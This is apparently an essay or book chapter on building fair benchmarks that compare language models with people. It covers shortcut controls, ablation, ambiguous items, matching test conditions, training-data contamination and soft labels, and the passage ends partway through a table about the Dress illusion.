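A benchmark builder can treat every shortcut to the right answer as a rival model. Suppose the builder wants to test whether a language model can infer people's preferences from the effort they make. One item might read: "There is a supermarket bakery next door to Ana's flat and an artisan bakery 20 minutes away. Both are open and charge the same. Ana walks to the artisan bakery. Whose bread does she prefer?" The options are the supermarket's, the artisan's and "can't tell".

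The intended reasoning leads to the answer "the artisan's", but so do at least three shortcuts. A system could name the place Ana went to without considering the alternatives, name whichever bakery the story mentions last, or pick the one that sounds nicer. The task designer needs to include conditions in which these shortcuts lead to wrong answers.

| Version of the story | Correct answer | Place she went | Last mentioned | Nicer-sounding |
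|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Artisan's | Right | Right | Right |
| Ends "…to the artisan bakery instead of the supermarket" | Artisan's | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The two bakeries trade places, and Ana walks to the supermarket | Supermarket's | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The bakery next door is closed today | Can't tell | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The builder can write each shortcut in a few lines of code and run it on the draft benchmark before testing any language model. All three shortcuts would score 100% on 100 items of the original kind. On a benchmark with 25 items of each kind, the first would score 75% and the other two would each score 50%. A language model that scored 75% might therefore have no grasp of effort, and the builder would have to check its results on the closed-bakery items to find out.

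A new condition can introduce a new shortcut. For example, a system might learn to answer "can't tell" whenever it reads the word "closed". The builder could counter this with a story in which the nearby bakery is closed on Mondays and Ana goes out on a Tuesday. No list of shortcuts is complete, and experts have missed important ones even when looking for them.

### Clever Hans

Mitchell uses the case of Clever Hans as a model for AI evaluation. In 1904 this German horse became famous as the first thinking animal. He tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, told the time and recognised playing cards. Sceptics first suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. An official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

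The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried other controls. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst concluded that the horse was reading slight changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. The questioners could not help making these changes, and Hans still got the answers right even when Pfungst tried to suppress his own.

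Sending Clever Hans's trainer away ruled out one source of the signal, but every other questioner who knew the answer also supplied it. Pfungst's controls removed the signal without changing the sums. A horse that could do arithmetic should have been able to do it for a questioner who didn't know the answer. Similarly, replacing one set of published benchmark questions with another does little good if both contain the same giveaway.

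### Helpers and hinderers

Mitchell also recounts a longer dispute over whether babies judge others by how they behave. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet show in which a wooden circle with large eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In one scene a "helper" pushed it to the top, and in another a "hinderer" pushed it back down. When offered the two characters, most infants reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls for some simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and concluded that infants evaluate others by their social behaviour.

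The scenes also differed in that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top in the helper's scene but never bounced in the hinderer's. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suspected that infants just liked the bouncing. They showed the scenes to three groups of sixteen 10-month-olds, with the climber bouncing at the top, at the bottom after being pushed down, or in both places. Infants who were judging helpfulness should have preferred the helper in all three groups, while infants who liked bouncing should have preferred the helper in the first group, the hinderer in the second, and neither in the third.

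The infants' choices depended on where the climber bounced. Twelve of 16 infants chose the helper when the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer when it bounced at the bottom, and the third group split evenly. In a separate experiment without bouncing, seven of eight infants preferred a neutral character to the helper, perhaps because they disliked seeing the helper bump into the climber.

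This design is good because the two hypotheses make opposite predictions for one group. The samples were small, though. An even split among 16 infants is compatible with a true share preferring the helper between about 25% and 75%, so the third group's result provides little evidence by itself.

Scarf's version of the show might also have differed in ways that mattered. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin compared the effects of bouncing and a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal, and concluded that infants' preferences depend on the gaze. If infants cannot tell that the climber wants to get up the hill, they have no reason to see a push upwards as help. A control condition that removes a shortcut can therefore fail if it also removes something the real ability needs.

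Other laboratories then had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, followed detailed advice from Hamlin but used animated videos and somewhat older infants. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a much larger study from 2024, tested 1,018 infants at 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 in the analysis. Of those, 49.34% preferred the helper, about the share expected by chance.

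The large study is strong evidence against a reliable preference in this procedure. It also makes the argument about bouncing less important, since there may have been no general effect to explain. But it doesn't settle whether infants evaluate others. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (July 2026) found a preference, but it used a different scene, with a ball, and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Either change might explain the different result. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of a decade of such joint studies, concludes that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix.

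AI evaluators can check that an effect is real more easily than the infant researchers could, because they can run a language model on thousands of new items in an afternoon. Mitchell complains that they seldom go on to investigate the effect's cause. The infant researchers spent 17 years devising controls for one another's explanations, whereas most AI studies stop at an accuracy score.

### Ablation

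A control condition tests whether a system is relying on something irrelevant. Ablation withholds one relevant piece of information at a time to test how much the system relies on it. Ying and colleagues recommend giving both people and machines the full and reduced versions of a task and comparing how their judgements and uncertainty change.

Suppose a manager tells an employee "Brilliant work". The reader also learns that the employee's report was full of errors, that the manager rarely praises anyone, and that the message ended with an eye-rolling emoji. People and a model rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the remark was sarcastic. These figures are invented:

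| Information given | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 91 |
| Without the errors | 70 | 90 |
| Without the manager's habits | 88 | 91 |
| Without the emoji | 75 | 20 |

When given all the information, the model differs from people by one point. The ablations show that it responds almost only to the emoji, while people use both the emoji and the errors. On a benchmark with only the full version, the model would have appeared to match people almost perfectly.

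Removing one clue at a time can mislead when either of two clues is enough for an answer, because taking away just one changes nothing and both look unimportant. The evaluator can check for this by also presenting each clue alone. Three clues give eight combinations, including the one with no clues, and testing them all is still practical for a short story.

An ablation can also remove information that anyone would need to answer, as with the half-deleted Winograd sentences. If a system still answers correctly, it must be getting the answer from something else.

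### Deliberate ambiguity

Ying and colleagues advise benchmark builders to keep items on which people disagree, and even to look for more, because items that everybody gets right cannot distinguish a system whose uncertainty matches people's from one that is always certain. Builders often discard items that divide people because such items have no clear answer to put in the key.

One example is the photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. The average response suggests high uncertainty, yet most individuals are sure of what they see. A blurred photograph of an animal could split people between "dog" and "wolf" in the same way, but with everyone unsure. A model of human vision should treat the two pictures differently. To test whether a model does, the evaluator has to collect each person's confidence as well as their answer.

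Disagreement is useful only if it comes from the right source. People may disagree about a blurred picture because it doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. They may also see the same thing but answer differently because they interpret a badly worded question differently. Ying and colleagues warn that both kinds of ambiguity produce a spread of responses but involve different abilities, so the builder should decide which kind the benchmark is about.

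One item from an existing benchmark shows how hard this can be to judge by eye. The task is to decide whether "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is a supportive statement. The answer key lists it as not supportive, but Ying and colleagues' participants gave it an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, with a wide spread. The statement appears without its conversation, so readers have to guess what the speaker was responding to. The word "supportive" is also unclear, since the speaker could be supporting the artist, the person being addressed, or one side of an argument.

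The builder can test separately whether the wording or the missing context caused the disagreement. The first test keeps the statement and makes the question more exact, for instance "Does the speaker take the artist's side?" If people now agree, the wording caused the disagreement. The second test keeps the original question and adds the preceding messages. If people now agree, the missing context was the cause. Asking a few participants to explain the question in their own words is an easier first check.

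### Simple or realistic tasks

All the tasks so far are small and artificial, and some researchers doubt that such tasks can support general conclusions about a mind. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, argue for tasks with more of the variety and complexity of ordinary life. They would keep simple experiments, but they think a theory should also predict behaviour in increasingly realistic settings.

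They argue that simple tasks let too many explanations succeed. In experiments on how people learn which response goes with which picture, behaviour that looked like value learning could also have come from working memory combined with a simpler habit of association. The two accounts predicted much the same behaviour when people learned two or three pictures. Anne Collins found that the predictions diverged when people had to learn a handful of pictures at once, which strained working memory.

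The same problem arises in studies of how people plan routes. Someone on the way to one place may notice another place that will be useful later. Earlier experiments used worlds of about 13 locations, where planning a new route takes hardly any time, so a person who plans on the spot looks the same as one who rehearsed the detour in advance and remembered it. In a larger world, planning on the spot should be slow, but people still found the detours quickly, which favoured advance rehearsal.

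Carvalho and Lampinen also give examples of behaviour that changes with the setting. In one study, 10% of participants who read about a runaway trolley said they would push a person off a footbridge to save five others. In a virtual-reality version, 65% did so. Mice typically need about 10,000 trials over several weeks to reach 67% accuracy in a standard two-choice task, but they learned the way through a maze with 63 junctions in a few hours, after about 10 rewards.

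These last two comparisons show that results from a simple task may not carry over to a richer one. They are less informative about why, because the settings differed in many ways at once. In the virtual-reality version, for instance, participants performed an action instead of judging it. The working-memory study is more informative about causes because the researcher changed only the number of pictures. It supports using harder tasks more clearly than it supports using realistic ones.

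Lampinen's blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI* also warns against what he calls "setting your own homework". A researcher who believes that people reason by formal logic will tend to invent a task that is really a logic problem, and a logic program will then do well on it. Lampinen and Carvalho recommend that researchers keep the task fixed while they develop a model, and preferably use tasks that somebody else designed. The advice also applies to AI companies, which often publish a benchmark alongside the system that does best on it.

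The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that predicting human data well is not enough to show that a neural network sees as people do, and they defend controlled experiments as a test. Networks that label photographs well also predict some of the brain activity and behaviour of people looking at those photographs. Some researchers took high scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark of such predictions, as a sign of human-like vision. Bowers and colleagues listed nine experiments, each with images made to test a specific hypothesis about human vision, in which networks failed to behave like people.

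One of these experiments shows why realistic images can hide a difference between people and neural networks. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things have fur and elephant-shaped things have wrinkled skin, so even a large set of these photographs cannot show whether a system identifies objects by shape or by texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on photographs relied on texture much more than people did.

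Defenders of simple experiments can also answer the criticism that their tasks are too far from real life. Even a plain line drawing tests a visual system shaped by a lifetime of varied experience. If a network trained on millions of photographs responds differently to the drawing, it has probably learned to process images differently than people do.

The nine experiments are good evidence that those networks did not see as people do, and that an overall score on natural images can fail to reveal this. They don't show that a model which passes simple experiments would work in the real world. A program written to reproduce one visual illusion, for example, might be unable to recognise a cat. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argues that successful models should account for both hypothesis-driven experiments and observational data.

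The two sides disagree less about method than their argument suggests. The maintainers of Brain-Score added many of the images from the nine experiments to their benchmark, and Carvalho and Lampinen cite this as an example to follow. *MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox for testing vision networks on key psychological experiments. Carvalho and Lampinen themselves warn that natural data may seldom include the difficult cases that expose a weakness. They recommend starting with rich, varied material, then deliberately changing one feature, as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture.

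For the bakery benchmark, this would mean using the same four conditions in hundreds of stories, about commuting, holidays or choosing a school, and placing some of them inside long conversations full of irrelevant detail. If the model passes the short versions and fails the long ones, it can make the inference but fails to make it in a realistic setting. A builder who tested only long conversations could not distinguish that failure from an inability to reason about effort.

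Ying and colleagues note that a task that is natural for a person may not be natural for an AI system, and they consider how to establish realism for both an open question. For example, a long written transcript of a family argument is ordinary input for a language model, but most people would hear such an argument rather than read it.

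## Giving people and machines a comparable test

A person and a language model can read the same transcript of a family argument but answer questions about it under different conditions. The person may have five seconds to answer and no chance to look back, while the model has the whole text in its input. Or the person may have done ten practice questions with feedback, while the model gets one question and no explanation. Either difference can affect scores even if the person and the model understand arguments equally well. Evaluators therefore need to match the conditions, or report how they differ and work out whether the differences favour the person or the model.

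### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what somebody does on a given occasion. For example, English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed" even though they know the past tense is "swam". The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs the same distinction, and that researchers who study infants and animals have already learned how to use it.

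Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to care where they land. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies a puppet show, they looked longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as if surprised. Watching the show didn't require them to use their hands, so poor motor control couldn't hide what they knew.

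A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

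A standard test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, missed this ability in dogs. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, carries the container out of the dog's view, leaves the treat in a new place and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, and early researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes later work showing that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the treat. Several other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

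The same paper gives a parallel from language models, which process text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token. If a model splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, it reads 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 999999 as 999 and 999, so the columns of a sum don't line up. Splitting from the right turns the first number into 1, 234 and 567, and the columns line up. Voudouris and colleagues cite research in which this change greatly improved models' arithmetic. A poor score on long sums may therefore reflect how the model receives the digits more than whether it can add.

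Splitting digits into tokens is an example of an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that AI researchers usually apply Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance only to a model's successes. They readily suspect that a success came from a shortcut, but assume that a failure shows a lack of ability. Psychologists question both successes and failures, since a student can pass by cheating or fail because of nerves.

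### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", although other nouns separate each verb from its subject. In 2022 Lakretz and others reported that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this sort. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt in place of the training. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

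This result undermines the original comparison, but it doesn't prove that the new one was equal. A few examples may explain the task, as training does for people, or they may teach the pattern being tested. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using examples that show the format but not the pattern.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) gives people and 31 language models a comparable test of sentence comprehension. One item is the sentence "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", followed by a question about whom the student liked. GPT-5 answered 98% of such questions correctly, and people answered 32.3% correctly.

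This time the conditions favoured the models. They received the whole sentence, while people saw one word at a time, for 400 milliseconds each, and then had five seconds to answer. Late answers counted as wrong. The study is good evidence that GPT-5 has little trouble with two levels of nesting, but weak evidence about how well people would understand the same sentence on paper.

Other models of that period still had trouble with deeper nesting and harder questions. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) used sentences with up to six nested clauses and asked about chains of cause and effect as well as who did what. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning, fell from about 80% correct at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six. Versions that reasoned before answering did better. The human comparison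 was a pilot with 24 volunteers and stopped at four levels, so it cannot show whether people would have done better than the models at six.

### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To find out whether it distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied", an evaluator can ask it which is better English and have it reply "1" or "2". The evaluator can also just check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Asking adds demands, because the model has to interpret the question and match its answer to a number.

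*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared prompting with direct measurement of probabilities in four experiments on six models, from a small Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) to GPT-3.5. Each experiment used the direct measurement and three prompts. One experiment used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The two methods also agreed less when the prompted task was further from next-word prediction.

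Other researchers had asked GPT-3 or ChatGPT to judge sentences and, when the models answered wrongly, concluded that they did not grasp the grammar. Hu and Levy argue that such failures are inconclusive, because a model's probabilities may reflect a distinction that its answers do not.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined whether extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they again compared prompting the models with measuring the probabilities they assign. For number-pattern analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat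 is $3, but the right one is $1.50.

Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and this advantage shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant in every area except the trick questions, though the Pythia family of models mostly did not show it. The researchers also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods.

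Guessing may explain part of the gap on the analogies, since a model that cannot solve a puzzle will sometimes pick the right option but will hardly ever write the right answer. It cannot explain the gap in word prediction, where both methods measured the probability of the same word. So if an ability seems to "emerge" at a certain model size, that may be partly because models need to be that large to handle the test format.

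Newer models show related effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which a base model, one not trained to follow instructions, could not answer a false-belief test in the required format but might still show the ability in its probabilities. In *CogBattery*, models' token probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people's confidence ratings did. The models' stated confidence did so less well. Reasoning before answering can help a strong model but hinder a weak one. Amouyal and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5's average across seven difficult sentence types from 65.6% to about 89%, but lowered the smallest Qwen model's by about 26 points.

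Evaluators often cannot get token probabilities from commercial models. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models. When these probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can at least try several prompts and response formats and report how much the score changes.

Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. Hu and Levy quote Roni Katzir, who argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence and that extra time would not help it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) makes the related argument that current language models offer no good explanation of how people can recognise a deeply nested sentence as correct while finding it hard. That is a serious objection to treating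 a language model as a theory of human grammar. Katzir's claim about extra time now looks wrong, since GPT-5 gained more than 20 points from extra reasoning on the same questions.

### The conditions to match or report

Ivanova recommends giving people and models the same conditions by default, and highlighting and justifying any difference. If people get instructions, the model should too. If people do well without practice, a model that needs worked examples has not matched them.

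*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) shows how many such decisions even a careful comparison involves. It compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from a competition. In the 40 tasks, players had to find food in a virtual arena, for example by going round a barrier. The children watched a two-minute video of the rules and could repeat the tutorial rounds as often as they liked. The programs' developers had a similar practice arena. Neither side had seen the test tasks. The researchers excluded children and programs by the same rule, based on the four easiest tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%.

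The children had twice as long for each task, because of differences in reaction time and in how clearly they could see the arena. The adjustment was reasonable, and the researchers reported it, but it favoured the children, who did better. If the researchers had also reported results with equal time, readers could have seen how much the extra time mattered.

A person or model that misunderstands the instructions gives wrong answers that look like a lack of ability, so the misunderstanding can go unnoticed. A few very easy trials at the start will catch many such cases in both people and models.

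Practice, examples and feedback all give a participant information about the task, so the evaluator should count them together. If people heard "correct" or "wrong" after each of ten practice trials, the nearest equivalent for a language model is a prompt with ten trials, each followed by an answer and a verdict. Feedback during the test is a separate matter, because it lets the participant keep learning.

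The response format can create a difference between people and machines or hide one. Some image-recognition networks, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". No person would have done this unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people picked the network's label more often than chance. If the options are numbered, the evaluator should also vary their order, because a model may be biased towards the first one.

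The closest equivalent to a human time limit in a language model is the reasoning budget, the number of tokens the model may generate before it answers. Nobody knows how many tokens equal five seconds of human thought, so the evaluator has to report both the time limit and the budget, and ideally test more than one budget. If the score keeps rising with the budget, it is a poor estimate of the model's best performance.

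Memory aids and tools include pen and paper, calculators, web search and the ability to run code. They mattered in the dispute over letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, which people solved much better than GPT models did. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Taylor Webb and others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did unreliably without a program to help. People also had to keep track of positions, but they could look back at the printed alphabet. A tool that only counts removes an auxiliary demand, but one that also searches for the rule behind the puzzle may do the reasoning being tested.

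The number of attempts can greatly change a score. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly on each independent attempt, and the evaluator allows five attempts and counts any correct one, the model passes about 99% of the items (1 − 0.4⁵). Image benchmarks have often given credit when the right label was among a network's top few choices, while people usually gave one answer. People and models should have the same number of attempts under the same scoring rule.

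### What visible letters do to a memory test

In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and in the 2-back version the participant says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. In the sequence K, T, K, R, T, the second K is a match, but the second T is not, because the first T came three places earlier rather than two. Psychologists call such a near miss a lure.

For people, each letter disappears before the next one appears. They have to remember the last two letters in order, drop the older one when a new letter arrives, and resist the feeling that T is familiar. In *CogBattery*'s text version, each letter has a numbered position, and all the earlier letters and answers stay in the model's input. The model only has to find the letter two positions back and compare it with the current one. This tests whether the model can follow the rule and look up the right item,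 but it hardly tests memory as psychologists understand it. Models in the study still accepted many letters that didn't match, an error that forgetting a vanished letter can't explain.

An evaluator could give people and the model the same task by showing people the whole list too, but it would then test looking things up. Alternatively, the evaluator could delete the earlier letters and let the model pass a short note to itself after each letter. This would test updating, but the evaluator would have to choose the length of the note, and a note with room for two letters can hold everything that 2-back requires the model to remember.

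It may be better to state plainly any change made to the human task. For each of its 13 tasks, *CogBattery* labels materials that stay visible, time limits that no longer apply, and items that are the same as in the human study.

### Contamination and fresh items

Contamination occurs when a system's training data contain test items or their answers. A model trained on an item may repeat the answer instead of working it out, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on new problems. Ivanova distinguishes this from training on other items of the same task, which amounts to a great deal of practice, though the same model may have had both kinds of training.

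Classic psychology items are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. There are few of them, and textbooks, articles and websites reprint them for decades, usually with the answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. The original Winograd set has fewer than 300 sentences, all of them now online. Replacing "trophy" with "prize" in one of these sentences does not help much, because the two words are so closely associated that the model may still give the old answer. Outsiders usually cannot check the training data of closed models.

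One remedy is to use material that did not exist when training ended. Hu and Levy built 222 items from news articles published between 20 and 26 March 2023, later than the documented training data of the models they tested. Another is to generate items by a rule that produces unlikely combinations. Madhusudan and colleagues gave each noun in a sentence the verbs that belonged to another noun, so that doctors patrolled and police officers cross-examined. Such sentences are unlikely to be in any training set, and knowing what doctors normally do does not help with them.

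For a false-belief test, a test designer could keep the logic of the Sally-Anne story and replace everything else. Priya puts a parcel on shelf 14 and goes to lunch. While she is out, Tom moves it to shelf 31. Where will Priya look first? Neither shelf is a more natural place for a parcel, so general knowledge doesn't favour either answer. A second version, in which Priya watches Tom move the parcel, would reveal whether a model always names the first shelf. New wording guards against memorised answers, but a model trained on thousands of false-belief stories will still have had more practice than the human participants.

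New test items also need checking. Online workers wrote the sentences for WinoGrande, a much larger successor to the Winograd set, and Ivanova notes that some contained typing errors or unwarranted assumptions, such as that someone good at maths is probably a professor. Items written by a language model carry the further risk that they may resemble the model's training data or the patterns it tends to produce. Madhusudan and colleagues had a Claude model supply verbs for their sentences and then tested an earlier Claude model. They checked the sentences by hand, but it is better to avoid this overlap where possible.

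People should answer the new items too. Suppose a model scores 95% on the famous items and 70% on fresh ones, while people score 90% and 88%. The model's score drops 23 percentage points more than theirs, which suggests contamination or reliance on familiar wording. If people had also fallen to about 65%, harder new items would be the likelier explanation. The evaluator should recruit people who do not know the famous items, since participants who remember the answers can also get them right without solving the problems.

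### When equal conditions are the wrong aim

Researchers can impose some human limits on a machine. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a vision network call a cat a dog. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and others passed pictures through a model of the human retina before networks classified them. The changes that still made those networks misclassify a cat also made it look doglike to people, at least at a glance. For language, Hu and Levy cite a 2022 study in which Michael Hahn and others degraded a model's record of earlier words. The model then had human-like difficulty with nested sentences.

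Evaluators cannot remove some other differences between people and machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm does not get tired, and that a driver looking for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about people and streets. Evaluators also cannot have a volunteer read all the text a language model was trained on.

Identical materials can make a comparison unfair. Psychologists reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate all three. Firestone gives a similar case from vision. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the piece is made slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, and Ullman and others concluded that networks recognised objects in a fundamentally different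 way. However, the researchers had selected the pieces using people's responses. When another team selected pieces using a network's responses, the network's accuracy collapsed too. The sudden collapse therefore did not distinguish people from the network, although the two still relied on different parts of the picture.

Adjustments like these can turn into excuses. Whenever a model fails, its defenders can name some demand that might have got in the way, and if they never have to test that explanation, no failure will count against the model. They should say which demand they suspect and predict that the model will succeed on new items once that demand is removed. If the model still fails, as Nim did with sign language, the case for a real difference is stronger.

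Even then, the conclusion is provisional. Firestone's main example of a deep difference was a study in which nine image networks could barely tell whether two shapes were the same. The researchers blamed the networks' design, in which signals travel only forwards, with no feedback connections. Five months after Firestone's article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections.

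Whether a test is fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. To show that a model has an ability at all, the evaluator should remove as many irrelevant obstacles as possible. To show that the ability is human-level, the evaluator should give people and the model comparable help. To show that the model makes the same memory errors as people, the test has to keep the memory load that causes those errors, so a test of memory for letters can't leave the letters visible. A company that wants a model to check invoices should test it with the tools and time it will have at work, regardless of what people would need for the same task.

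### A form for reviewers

A reviewer can use the table below for any comparison between people and a model. For the nested-sentence study by Amouyal and colleagues, the reviewer would record in the time row that people saw each word for 400 milliseconds and had five seconds to answer, while the model had no such limit, which favoured the model. The reviewer can then use the last column to judge how far to trust the result. The winner's lead is probably real if the differences favour the side that lost, but it may be partly or wholly due to the conditions if they favour the winner.

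| Condition | What to record | People | Model | Which side gains, and does it matter for the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exact wording; any check that the participant understood | | | |
| Practice and examples | Number; whether they contain the structure under test | | | |
| Feedback | None, during practice only, or throughout | | | |
| Response format | Free answer, fixed options or probabilities; order of options | | | |
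| Time | Limits on viewing and answering | | | |
| Reasoning budget | Whether the participant can work in steps; the model's token limit | | | |
| Memory aids | What stays visible; notes or paper | | | |
| Tools | Calculator, search or code, and what each one does | | | |
| Attempts | Number per item; whether the score is the first, the average or the best | | | |
| Earlier exposure | Date and source of items; model's training cut-off; whether people knew the items | | | |
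| Exclusions | Rule for dropping participants, runs or invalid answers | | | |

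## Collecting the human data

An evaluator who has matched the test conditions still needs human answers to compare with the machine's. Many benchmarks have only an answer key, which may record the designer's opinion or the majority vote of a few annotators. A benchmark of human-likeness needs to record how many people choose each answer, how sure they are, and who they are. Collecting this data usually takes more participants than benchmark builders recruit, and builders must now also check that participants answer for themselves.

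### Published answer keys and people's answers

Ying and colleagues checked how well the answer keys of nine benchmarks match people's judgements. They took 30 items from each benchmark and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. Participants answered by moving a slider between 0 and 100, for example from "definitely not ironic" to "definitely ironic", then rated their confidence on a second slider. Items with several possible answers had a slider for each answer.

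Averaged over the nine tasks, people agreed with the published label 69.7% of the time.

| Task | Average responses per item | Agreement with the label | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social support | 11 | 45% | 33% |
| Ambiguous social stories | 4 | 53% | 25% |
| Everyday social situations | 6 | 68% | 33% |
| Moral permissibility | 11 | 72% | 50% |
| Irony | 9 | 73% | 50% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 7 | 73% | 50% |
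| Dark humour | 22 | 73% | 50% |
| Theory of mind | 9.5 | 82% | 50% |
| Simple ethical questions | 10 | 88% | 33% or 50% |

The social-support task has three options (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so by the paper's own rule chance is 33%. The paper gives it as 50%, which would mean that people did worse than guessing. They actually did better than guessing, but disagreed with the answer key more than half the time.

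The agreement figures also depend on how the researchers turned slider ratings into answers. For social support, they counted ratings up to 33 as unsupportive, 34 to 66 as neutral, and anything higher as supportive. The statement about "discussing her art", which the key lists as unsupportive, averaged 69.4, just inside the supportive range. On yes/no tasks, a rating of 51 counted the same as a rating of 100.

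When each answer had its own slider, only the highest-rated one counted. In one item, Jan searches the house because she is scared there might be a robber, and the question is why she did this. The official answer is "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also found "be safe" and "secure" very likely. Someone who rated the official answer 88 and "be safe" 90 would count as disagreeing with the key.

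The researchers chose benchmarks that need no specialist knowledge, and many of them concern language and social judgement, where people are likely to disagree. The 69.7% is therefore not an estimate for benchmarks in general. An earlier version of the paper, with 240 participants and a tenth task about film dialogue, reported 63.5%. On 27% of the items in that version, fewer than half the participants chose the official label.

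Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. Some participants may have made mistakes on the theory-of-mind items. In such cases, a builder who wants to measure correct reasoning can keep the answer key, but one who wants to measure human-likeness also needs to record the mistakes.

### What a majority answer leaves out

A soft label records the reference answer as a distribution or a graded rating instead of one correct option. If 51 of 100 people call one comment toxic and 95 call another toxic, a majority vote labels both "toxic" and discards the difference. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates this problem with a similar pair.

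A majority key can also reward the less human-like of two systems. Suppose 70% of people find a remark ironic. A system that calls it ironic on 70% of its runs behaves like the population but scores 70% against the key, while one that calls it ironic every time scores 100%. The first system does better if the evaluator instead measures how far each system's distribution of answers is from the human one.

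Builders can make a soft label by counting many people's choices or by asking each person for a graded answer. The two methods give different information, as the photograph of the dress shows.

### The Dress

Ordinary colour illusions affect everyone in the same way, but people see the dress in different colours. According to *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis*, many researchers think this is because people make different assumptions about the lighting. The visual system corrects for the light that seems to be falling on an object. Someone who assumes cool, bluish light discounts the blue and sees white and gold, while someone who assumes warm light discounts the yellow and sees blue and black.

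*Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* asked 52 people to name the colours of the dress. 40% said white and gold, 29% said blue and black, and 31% described some mixture, such as "blue and gold" or "periwinkle gold". A question that offered only white and gold or blue and black would have hidden this third group, so the response format can change the soft label.

The three items below have the same average rating for different reasons. The figures are invented.

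| Item | Individual ratings | Average rating | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dress: is it white and gold? | Half near 5, half near 95 | 50 | 90 |
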